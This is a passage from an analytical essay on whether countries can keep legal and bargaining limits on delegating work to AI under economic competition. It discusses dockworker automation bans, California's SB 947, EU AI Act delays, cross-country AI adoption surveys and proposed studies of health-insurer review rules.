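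The United States and China have so far discussed accidents and weapons. By late September 2026, they had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from Chinese state media. At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

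Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. That version would let AI choose every target once a person had ordered the attack.

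VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. Joe Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that in writing.

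The United States and China have kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

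Even a binding version of the Shenzhen understanding would leave both armies free to delegate much of their logistics and intelligence work to AI. It would not limit civilian delegation in either country, so a third country with strict workplace rules would still face the same economic pressure.

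## Who would defend limits on AI delegation

A country that limits AI delegation while its rivals do not will need people at home who defend the limit. Labor protections had such defenders, including some employers.

In coordinated economies, many workers had learned skills that only one industry used, and their employers had designed products around those skills. Both investments kept their value only while the existing rules lasted. Hall and Soskice therefore expected cross-class coalitions, in which firms and workers who benefit from a rule defend it together against firms and workers who would do better without it.

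A German dispute shows how such ties can protect a rule. In 1996, the government cut the legal minimum for employer sick pay from 100 to 80 percent of wages. Daimler-Benz announced that it would apply the cut but backed down within weeks after its workers protested. The metal industry's next agreement kept full sick pay. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen's explanation is that German exporters had a lot to lose from a long dispute, because they relied on their employees' cooperation and kept little stock in reserve.

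### Employers who had no alternative

Daimler-Benz didn't want to pay full sick pay, but it decided that a fight would cost too much. The sociologist Walter Korpi argued in 2006 that most employers who seemed to support social protections had, like Daimler-Benz, merely accepted what they could not prevent. If he is right, employers will stop defending a rule once they no longer need the workers it protects.

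Swedish employers partly fit this description. From the 1930s on, they helped build central wage bargaining, partly to hold down wages in the building trades. The engineering employers left it in 1983 because they wanted more freedom to pay skilled workers extra, and the national employers' confederation gave it up in 1990. But in 1997, industrial employers signed a new agreement with the unions to coordinate wage talks, because they still needed predictable wages and few strikes.

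Korpi is probably right that many employers accepted labor protections only reluctantly, but reluctant acceptance can keep a rule in place for decades. It lasted because employers never had a complete alternative to skilled workers. Even a firm that moved its factory abroad had to find skilled people there. An AI system that can do the whole job removes that need, so employers would probably abandon limits on AI delegation sooner than they abandoned labor protections.

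### What each group would lose from repeal

Licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who spend years qualifying, would lose income directly because competition from AI would lower the price of their work. California adopted two limits on delegating such work to AI in 2026. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other bars lawyers from handing core work over entirely to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

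A partner in a law firm might gain from replacing ten junior lawyers with AI, as long as clients still need a licensed lawyer's signature. Professions may therefore fight hard to keep the signature requirement, but much less hard to keep human workers doing the work behind it.

Firms with long-serving staff most resemble the employers in the old coalitions. A bank with 5,000 experienced loan officers has an advantage over new competitors that it would lose if a start-up could make the same decisions with AI instead of officers. While the bank still needs its officers, it has a reason to defend a limit that binds every bank. Once AI can do their work well, the bank will weigh the savings from replacing them against severance pay and may come to oppose the limit.

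Public employees would lose jobs too, and their employer can't move abroad. They are also numerous enough to matter in elections. But a new government can withdraw protections that have no basis in law. Equitable Growth reports that the White House budget office encouraged federal agencies in March 2024 to consult employee unions about AI, and that the Trump administration later rescinded this guidance.

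Insurers would lose little from repeal. Requiring a person to approve a decision makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a mistake, and without that requirement some risks would be harder to price. But insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and they may earn money by insuring AI systems.

Without limits on AI delegation, unions would lose members, dues and the influence that comes with both. But an employer may be able to compensate a union for the lost dues, which makes unions less dependable defenders of limits than they look.

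If limits on AI delegation were repealed, voters who dislike automated decisions would lose access to a person who can reconsider their case. There may be millions of these voters, but someone who applies for a loan every ten years will rarely campaign about it. The companies that gain from repeal have a much stronger reason to lobby, except perhaps after a scandal that angers the public.

### Three recent limits and what employers got in return

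American dockworkers won the strictest of three recent limits. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the East and Gulf Coasts, held a three-day strike, its first along the whole coast since 1977. In March 2025, it signed a six-year contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX).

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", until September 2030. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. These bans reserve tasks for people. Before buying most other new technology, an employer must negotiate staffing with the local union for up to 120 days. If they disagree, the dispute goes to a joint committee and then to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a machine and influence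 how many people work with it, but the arbitrator may still allow it.

A terminal that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labor if the terminal refuses to admit the violation.

In return, employers may expand their use of large cranes that stack containers more densely in the yard. Workers can operate these remotely, but each new crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Employers also obtained a policy against accepting a shift and not turning up, and a no-strike clause with some exceptions. USMX (2025) reported that its members supported the deal unanimously. The deal raises the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour. The union's president put the total cost at $35 billion, up from $18 billion for the previous contract, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for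 approval*.

According to *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, a report in the pro-union magazine Labor Notes, employers want automation partly because it would make strikes less damaging. The ban on full automation therefore protects the union's ability to strike as well as its members' jobs. Few other workers could win the same terms, because the work of unloading New Jersey's cargo can't move overseas and Donald Trump backed the union shortly before he took office. Even so, fully autonomous cranes already operate on the West Coast under a different union's agreement, so trade competition did not force the same outcome on both coasts.

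The same industry shows how money can replace a limit. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid dockworkers a royalty on containerized cargo to compensate for jobs lost to containers. Labor Notes reports that the ILA collects 10 percent of these royalties as dues, compared with 0.9 percent of ordinary income. A union with this arrangement can stay rich even as its members lose work.

California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, is an approval rule. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must disregard the system's output if that person can't confirm it. The law does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out.

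Employers got a much narrower law than its union sponsors had wanted. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the vetoed bill, then promised a new one "without undue burdens on businesses" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025).

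Lawmakers weakened the new bill further as it passed through the legislature. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes a March version that required an independent investigation whenever an automated system had assisted in a dismissal. By June, the bill required one only if the employer had relied primarily on the system. The signed law requires less than an investigation, since the reviewer may check the decision against the same data the system used. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers also removed the workers' right to sue and the protection for gig workers.

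It is unclear whether employers bargained for these cuts or lawmakers made them to avoid another veto. A business coalition still opposed the June version, warning of compliance burdens and costly litigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper check takes a manager two hours and costs $120. If the penalty is the only risk, the employer saves money by skipping the check whenever the chance of getting caught is below 24 percent. Officials can also seek other remedies, so the deterrent is somewhat stronger than this.

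The law also does not cover the largest form of delegation, replacing workers with AI. A bank may not let AI alone choose which loan officer to dismiss, but it may dismiss all of them and give their work to AI. A companion law only requires the bank to disclose more about the automation in its mass layoff notice.

Deutsche Telekom's agreements with its works councils come from a coordinated economy, where the employer has more reason to keep the rules. Besides providing the right to negotiate over new tools, the agreements restrict supervisors' access to data on individual performance and require that the data be used to develop staff rather than discipline them. Management must also present its plans for digital technology and negotiate their effects on jobs and service. Joint committees review AI systems and the use of employee data. Under a 2024 agreement, employees choose their shifts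 and an AI system turns their choices into a schedule.

Equitable Growth reports that management gained more flexible staffing and greater trust in controversial tools, such as software that analyzes recorded customer calls. A 2021 reform of German law gives the works councils additional support by requiring companies to pay for an expert to advise the councils on AI.

Only the Telekom case looks much like a cross-class coalition. The port employers accepted a limit in exchange for labor peace and room to expand, while California's business groups opposed the limit in their state. Telekom's managers benefit from the agreements because they still need employees to use the AI tools and correct the tools' mistakes. They may lose interest in the agreements once the tools work without that help.

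### How delegation weakens its own opponents

A strike works because the employer loses money while people stay away. Let *V* be the value of a day's work with the staff present, and *A* the value of what the employer could produce that day with AI alone. The daily loss from a strike is

*V* − *A*

Suppose a call center produces $1 million worth of service a day. If nothing can replace the staff, a strike costs the employer $1 million a day. If AI could handle enough calls to save $700,000 of that, the strike costs $300,000 a day, and the employer will offer much less to end it. The next contract may then allow more delegation, which weakens the union further in the following negotiation.

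If the company can switch on the AI system when a strike begins, the staff have already lost much of their leverage, even if the system isn't in regular use. Dockworkers have some protection because a port would need years to install automated cranes after the ban expired, whereas a bank could start using software on the day its contract ended.

However, giving AI more tasks doesn't always weaken the workers who remain. Containers eliminated most of the work of loading ships by hand, but the remaining dockworkers can still stop a port. If AI handles nine tenths of a process and nobody can replace the people who do the rest, those people may be able to demand a great deal. They lose that power when AI can do the last tenth acceptably well. A union could therefore look strong until shortly before it becomes powerless, and by then it may be too late to negotiate a limit.

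Offshoring also gave employers an alternative to their workers, and often they only had to threaten it. The labor researcher Kate Bronfenbrenner studied American union elections in 1998 and 1999. Employers threatened to close all or part of the workplace in about two thirds of campaigns in industries that could relocate, such as manufacturing, compared with about a third in industries that mostly couldn't, such as health care and construction.

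Labor protections survived offshoring in several countries partly because so much work could not be moved abroad. Nurses, teachers and transport workers kept their ability to strike, and in the United States union membership is now far more common in government than in private companies. Governments also wrote some protections into law, so the protections did not depend entirely on strikes to survive. Offshoring is a fair guide to AI that takes over some tasks and leaves others to people.

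The experience of unions under trade competition is a poor guide to AI that can replace people in nearly every sector. AI might take over much of classroom teaching, for example, which employers can't move abroad. The pressure on unions from trade also eases as foreign workers eventually ask for higher wages, which would not happen with AI.

### Votes and early rules

Defenders of limits can reply that people keep their votes when employers no longer need them. Pensioners are good evidence for this, since they can't strike, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. In 1981, after Ronald Reagan's administration proposed sudden cuts to the benefits of people who retired early, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 against the cuts.

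In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that social programs create their own defenders, because people plan their lives around them. A new rule needs time to gain such defenders. In one of Pierson's exceptions, Margaret Thatcher's government sharply cut a British earnings-related pension that had begun only in 1978, before many people depended on it.

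A limit on AI delegation could gain defenders in a similar way. If the law requires people to decide some loan applications, banks will train officers for that work, and those officers will want to protect their careers. Companies that check AI systems for compliance will lose business if the government repeals the requirement. California has created a registry for AI auditors, according to ITPro. Employers are also less likely to fight a limit while AI is too unreliable to replace many people, because they give up little by accepting it.

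The dockworkers' ban is a small example of a limit that lasted. Labor Notes reports that the union kept existing protections against full automation, and FreightWaves reported the phrase "devoid of human interaction" during negotiations for the earlier contract. The employers had years to plan around the ban before they agreed to renew it. One renewal is weak evidence that they will renew it again, because the technology may be much better in 2030.

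Lawmakers who adopt rules early risk limiting the wrong tasks, because they don't yet know what AI will do well. Few people will defend a useless rule, and repealing it may discredit better limits. A rule that lets employees renegotiate limits as AI changes avoids some of this problem, but it depends on their bargaining power, which delegation may reduce.

The appeal to votes could fail even in a healthy democracy, because voters may choose to repeal the limit. Pensioners receive money every month, but most people would notice a right to human review only when something went wrong, long after they had noticed higher taxes and slower services. If a neighboring country shared its gains from AI widely, many voters might prefer its policy, and the remaining loan officers would be too few to outvote them.

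Workers who defend a limit may also accept payment to give it up. Container royalties compensated dockworkers for lost work, and an AI company or a government could offer other workers a similar deal. This might be good for current workers and even for the country. But people who would have entered the occupation later have no say, and once nobody trains for it, the limit loses its most committed supporters.

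A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes might also ignore their votes. When a government refuses to accept an election result, people can strike or withhold taxes, and officials and soldiers can refuse to carry out orders. These responses all work better if the government needs the people involved, so the power of the vote depends partly on citizens' economic usefulness.

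This danger is greatest in a country that has automated most of its economy and its security forces. A country with a working democracy and a mostly human workforce is more likely to lose its limits because voters tire of paying for them.

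## What national differences show so far and what would settle the question

By late 2026, several governments had adopted limits on AI delegation, so researchers could start to observe how long voters and firms tolerate them. Most of these limits are new and cost little, so they are weak evidence about whether a country can keep a limit that its rivals don't have. National differences in how much people use AI are larger, but they mostly have causes other than these limits.

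### Which rules limit delegation

Most AI laws don't limit how much companies can delegate to AI. Since August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and to label deepfakes, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models also have reporting duties in the EU, and California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. A bank could use a model that meets all these requirements, tell its customers about it, and still let it decide every loan.

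The labeling duty may have a small side effect on delegation. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, the duty apparently covers text only if nobody has reviewed or edited it, so a newspaper could avoid the label by having an editor read the article first.

The rules in this table do limit delegation, at least on paper.

| Place | Limit | Form | Start |
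|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious decisions about a person may not rest on automated processing alone, with exceptions | Approval rule | 2018 |
| EU | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI systems | Weak approval rule | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU | Only a person may suspend or dismiss a platform worker, such as a food courier | Reserved task | National laws due December 2026 |
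| Germany | Works councils must agree to technology that can monitor employees | Bargaining rule | 1972 |
| California | A clinician must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Approval rule | January 2025 |
| California | A person must corroborate a dismissal that relies mainly on AI | Approval rule | July 2027 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide psychotherapy | Reserved task | August 2025 |
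| China | People may refuse a serious decision that rests on automation alone | Approval rule | November 2021 |
| China | Only judges may decide court cases | Reserved task | December 2022 |

The human-oversight duty in the EU's AI Act is the broadest, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Companies that use them must assign oversight to trained people with enough authority. A bank might meet this duty with one loan officer who watches the system's statistics and can switch it off.

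The EU's older data protection regulation does more for someone whose loan application fails, because it prohibits serious decisions based solely on automated processing. But the exceptions are wide. A company may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person consents. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it, so having an officer copy the score onto a form may not be enough to avoid the prohibition.

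German works councils have more power over technology that can monitor staff. If a council and the employer can't agree on it, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. Nearly any AI system that records who used it could fall under this rule. But the rule is meant to protect employees from surveillance, and it gives them much less say over whether the company hands their work to AI. If a bank wants to replace all its loan officers, the council can negotiate severance pay and retraining but can't forbid the change. The rule also doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024, a Hamburg labor court let a company permit employees to use ChatGPT through private accounts, over the works council's objection, because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

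The United States has no general federal limit on AI delegation at work, and the Trump administration wants fewer state ones. In December 2025, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies need light regulation to win the AI race. This is the convergence thesis used as a political argument. The argument had failed in the Senate in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

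Chinese courts have protected some workers whom AI replaced. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes a man in Hangzhou who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models until AI took over the job. His employer offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal unlawful because replacement by AI was not the kind of major change in circumstances that lets an employer end a contract. In a similar Beijing case, an arbitration panel held that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not pass the risk to its employee.

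These rulings make replacing workers more expensive, but the companies can still use the AI, so the rulings are closer to dismissal protection than to a limit on delegation. They came while China's leaders were pushing industries to adopt AI widely (KIOS, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026). *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes workers there as still vulnerable. The rules may change soon, since China's cabinet was working on "comprehensive legislation" (Zhang, *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, 2026).

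China and the EU have adopted fairly similar rules against fully automated decisions, despite their rivalry with each other and with the United States. The most likely reason is that such rules cost little. Courts and therapists have few foreign competitors, and none of the approval rules or reserved tasks in the table stops an exporter from automating its production. Germany's bargaining rule applies to exporters but doesn't set how much they may delegate to AI.

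### Whether competition explains the European delay

The AI Act's human-oversight duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, moved the start to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. The duties themselves have not changed, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

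The European Commission gave a practical reason for the delay. In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Commission vice president Henna Virkkunen says that companies first needed technical standards and guidelines, and denies that the EU is backing down. The Decoder cites a lawyer who also considered the original date practically impossible to meet.

But there are signs of competitive pressure too. The Decoder reports that Europe's competitiveness is a stated goal of the change, and TRT World mentions lobbying by technology companies and concerns from Washington. The treatment of machinery, a major European export, is a stronger sign. The Council of the EU announced that the AI Act will not apply directly to products under the EU's machinery regulation, although the Commission may add similar safety requirements to that regulation.

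Most of the delay doesn't follow this pattern. If fear of foreign competition had driven it, lawmakers would have had little reason to include policing and education, which face almost none. They also made some rules stricter. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that companies must again register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk category. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The lobbying is weak evidence either way, since companies would also oppose costly rules in a country without foreign trade.

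Whatever the motive, the delay may loosen the law for longer than 16 months. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its developer significantly changes it. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

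The postponement is weak evidence of competitive pressure. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence, because unfinished standards could no longer explain the delay.

Britain is a clearer case of loosening. It kept the EU's rule on automated decisions after Brexit, then relaxed it in a 2025 law that the government presented as a boost to growth. Companies may now automate most serious decisions if they let people contest the result and ask for a human to step in. This fits Hall and Soskice's forecast for liberal market economies, but it is only one case.

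### Why Americans use more AI at work

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. Forty-three percent of the American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 percent of the Europeans, whose national figures ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain. The gap had grown since mid-2025, with use rising by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by about 1 point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

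The researchers also asked AI users how many extra hours they would have needed the previous week without AI. If non-users count as saving nothing, AI saved 2.3 percent of all working hours in the United States and between 1.0 percent (France) and 1.8 percent (Britain) in the European countries. These are workers' own guesses, and an hour saved doesn't always become an hour of extra output. But even the largest difference, 1.3 percentage points between the United States and France, is well below the estimated cost of the French laws on firms with 50 or more employees.

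Part of the gap in AI use exists because Americans and Europeans have different jobs. Suppose 46 percent of Americans and 34 percent of Europeans work in offices, and 70 percent of American office workers and 20 percent of other Americans use AI. American use is then 43 percent. If Europeans in each type of job used AI as often as Americans do, European use would be 37 percent. It is actually 32 percent, so different jobs explain 6 points of the 11-point gap. Bick and colleagues made this kind of calculation with workers' age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size, and differences in these characteristics accounted for 55 percent of the gap.

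Employers' attitudes account for most of the rest. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, 47 percent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 percent if it didn't. American employers encouraged it more often. With encouragement included, the calculation explains more than 95 percent of the gap in five of the six countries and 67 percent in Britain, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026).

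None of this shows that encouragement causes use. Employers may encourage AI because their staff already like it, and people who use AI may be more likely to remember the encouragement.

The gap is also little evidence that Europe has deliberately held back. The same tools are available in all seven countries at similar prices, and the AI Act's human-oversight duties did not yet apply when the survey took place. Americans were also 11 to 41 percent more likely than Europeans, depending on the country, to use generative AI outside work, where labor rules don't apply. Europe had a similar lag with computers in the 1990s and 2000s, though no European country had limited their use. Earlier research attributes much of that lag to management.

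For the same reason, we can't infer from the gap whether voters would accept a loss they had chosen. Few people in Italy know how many hours AI saves in Ohio, and no Italian minister has to defend the difference. But a government that reserved loan decisions for people would have to defend the resulting costs at the next election.

The law could still affect AI use through managers. If a German manager can't introduce an AI tool until the works council agrees, she may not encourage anyone to use it, and the calculation would then count an effect of the law as an effect of her attitude. The available evidence gives this little support. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from early 2024. In jobs where AI could help a lot, workers with a say in workplace decisions were more likely to use it. But the survey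 measured influence in practice, which an employee can have without a works council and may lack with one.

### Dismissal rules and AI use

Cette and colleagues linked strict dismissal rules to lower AI adoption in high-turnover industries by combining a measure of each country's hiring and firing rules with each industry's staff turnover in the United States. If strict rules discourage AI because adopting it requires firms to reorganize their staff, the effect should be larger in industries where workers leave often, such as hotels, than in industries where people stay for decades. The researchers used American turnover because the rules could themselves affect turnover in Europe.

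The link was clearest for how extensively firms used AI. Where the combined measure was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was about half a standard deviation lower. The measure had no clear link with the share of firms using no AI. Strict rules may therefore do more to keep firms from expanding their use of AI than to keep them from trying it.

The study compares industries within each country, so it doesn't show that countries with strict rules use less AI overall. Sweden and Belgium have fairly strict dismissal protection, yet in 2025 they were among the four countries where more than 20 percent of firms used at least three kinds of AI.

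It also can't establish that the rules caused the difference. Cette and colleagues measured the rules once, before the period they studied, so they mostly compared places instead of following firms through a reform. The study covers only 15 countries, so some other national trait that matters most in high-turnover industries could produce the same result. For example, countries with strict rules might also have more family-run hotels with little use for AI. The finding did hold when they left out each country and industry in turn. They acknowledge that stronger conclusions would require data on individual firms and on rule changes unrelated to AI.

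Dismissal law could also affect AI use by changing what a country produces. Bothner, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues report in *Why is Europe lagging behind in high tech sectors?* that high-tech industries received 17 percent of business investment in the EU in 2021 and 33 percent in the United States. They also found that, across 25 EU countries, the high-tech share tended to be larger where dismissal rules were looser. If the rules caused this, some of the 55 percent that Bick and colleagues attribute to workers and firms would be an indirect effect of labor law.

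Bothner and colleagues tried to separate cause from coincidence by using the historical origins of each country's legal system, which long predate today's industries. But legal origins may also affect courts and banks, so this method doesn't isolate the effect of dismissal law. Bothner and colleagues also cite work by Viral Acharya and others linking stricter dismissal laws in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to more innovation, perhaps because employees felt safe enough to experiment.

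### Five tests

Better evidence would come from following actual limits on AI delegation over time. The table sets out five questions that such research could answer.

| Question | Data | Result that favors lasting divergence | Result that favors convergence | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit change what firms do? | Review times, reversed decisions and staffing, before and after | Firms under the limit still delegate less than similar firms years later | Firms delegate just as much while staff click through approvals | Some firms would have kept people involved anyway |
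| What is its net cost? | Output, prices and errors at firms just above and below a size threshold | The cost stays small as AI improves, or grows large without leading to repeal | The cost rises with each generation of AI and exemptions follow | Other rules start at the same firm size |
| Is repeal more common in traded than in sheltered sectors? | A register of limits and amendments, with each industry's exposure to trade | Limits last about equally long in both | Limits in traded sectors disappear first | AI may improve faster at the traded tasks |
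| Does it survive a jump in AI capability and a change of government? | The same register, with election dates and AI test scores on the restricted task | The limit still binds firms after both | Governments of different parties loosen it soon after AI improves | A recession or scandal at the same time |
| Do civilian limits survive defense exemptions? | Purchasing records and the share of firms that claim an exemption | The exempt share stays stable | Ordinary civilian firms increasingly claim it | Real growth in military production |

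Researchers should establish that a limit binds firms before they count its survival as evidence.

A register for the third and fourth questions should include exemptions, delays and weaker enforcement, since a limit can shrink without being repealed, as German sector bargaining did. It should also include proposals that failed because of fears about foreign competition. Lawmakers rarely limit AI in export industries, so without the failed proposals, the limits recorded in traded sectors would mostly be ones that lawmakers expected to cost little.

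Size thresholds can help measure what a rule costs firms, because firms may stay small to avoid it, as they do in France. The AI Omnibus created such a threshold by giving some relief to companies with up to 750 employees and 150 million euros in revenue, according to The Decoder. But the relief includes registration and documentation requirements, so firms that cluster just below the limit may be avoiding paperwork more than human oversight.

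Comparing firms across a border helps in studying only some rules. A researcher could compare German firms with Swiss ones a few miles away to study works council rights, which depend on where people work. The same comparison would be less useful for studying the AI Act, which also binds a Swiss company that offers a high-risk system in the EU.

The last question will probably be the hardest to answer, since governments keep much of their military purchasing secret.

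### A study of American health insurers

American health insurance would be a good place to study whether a limit on delegation changes firms' behavior. Insurers use software to identify treatments that may be medically unnecessary, and many states have long required a doctor to make the final decision to refuse coverage. That requirement can have little effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process.

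Several states have since adopted rules specifically for AI. California's took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026, and Texas, Maryland and Nebraska passed similar laws in 2025. Because the dates differ, researchers can compare states that have such a law with those that don't yet.

A better comparison is possible in the United States because federal law exempts employers from state insurance rules if they pay their employees' medical bills themselves. About two thirds of Americans with coverage through an employer are in these self-funded plans, and insurers that also sell state-regulated coverage often process the claims. In a state with the new law, the same insurer therefore handles some claims that the law covers and others that it doesn't.

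Suppose researchers obtain the average time that a doctor spends on each refusal. The figures below are invented.

| | Before (seconds) | After (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law, regulated plans | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| State with the law, exempt plans | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| State without it, regulated plans | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| State without it, exempt plans | 20 | 30 | +10 |

The estimated effect of the law is

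(60 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 45 seconds

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes review times for all claims in the state, such as a local scandal. The second removes the effect of anything that affects regulated plans across the country, such as new software for handling them.

The staggered dates can bias comparisons between states. If California's doctors are still slowing down in July 2026, comparing Arizona with California would understate the effect of Arizona's law. Each state should therefore serve as a comparison only until its own law passes. Researchers should also leave out the months between a law's passage and its start date, when insurers may already be adjusting.

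Longer reviews are not necessarily better, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. With the insurers' cooperation, researchers could add refusals they know to be wrong to the doctors' queue and count how many the doctors catch. If doctors catch no more of them after the law than before, the law has made reviews longer without improving the doctors' judgment.

An insurer that uses one system for all its customers might still slow down its reviews for everyone, and comparing against exempt claims would then understate the law's effect. Researchers could check for this by looking at insurers that operate only in states without such a law. With only five states, chance could also easily produce a difference. To judge how easily, researchers could randomly assign the five start dates to other states many times and see how often an effect of 45 seconds appears where there was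 no law.

The study would need about two years of data before each law and three years after it. For California and Arizona, that means January 2023 to July 2029. The study would show whether this type of approval rule changes what insurers do, but it would provide little evidence about foreign competition, which barely affects insurers.

### How long a limit must last to count as evidence

Even if the law works, it may cost insurers almost nothing. If insurers in a state deny a million claims a year, spending an extra 45 seconds on each takes 12,500 hours. At $150 an hour, that is less than $2 million, which they would hardly notice. So the law could last fifty years without showing that a country can keep a limit its rivals don't have.

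Suppose a cheap rule has a 2 percent chance of repeal each year whether or not the convergence thesis is true, while a costly rule has a 15 percent chance if the thesis is true and a 3 percent chance if it is false. These invented rates give the following chances of surviving ten years.

| | If the convergence thesis is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule | 82% | 82% |
| Costly rule | 20% | 74% |

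Someone who starts with no opinion on the thesis should still have none if the cheap rule survives. If the costly rule survives, she should be about 79 percent confident that the thesis is false, or about 66 percent confident if the rule has survived for only five years.

The ten years should start when the rule becomes costly, which may be long after it becomes law. Europe has had some version of its rule against solely automated decisions since 1995, but for most of that time few companies had software they would have trusted to decide alone. A researcher might start counting from the first year that firms could cut their costs by, say, 5 percent by ignoring the rule.

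Several costly rules would give an answer sooner. If three survived five years, and their survival were independent, an observer could be about 88 percent confident. They would not be independent, however, because the same advances in AI and the same recessions would affect all three. Each rule should also outlast at least one change of government, which in many countries takes four or five years and sometimes much longer.

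No limit in force in 2026 clearly meets the cost requirement. If a limit adopted in 2027 became costly by 2029, its survival would not be good evidence against the convergence thesis until about 2039. Evidence for the thesis could come much sooner, since several governments might repeal such limits within a year or two of an advance in AI.
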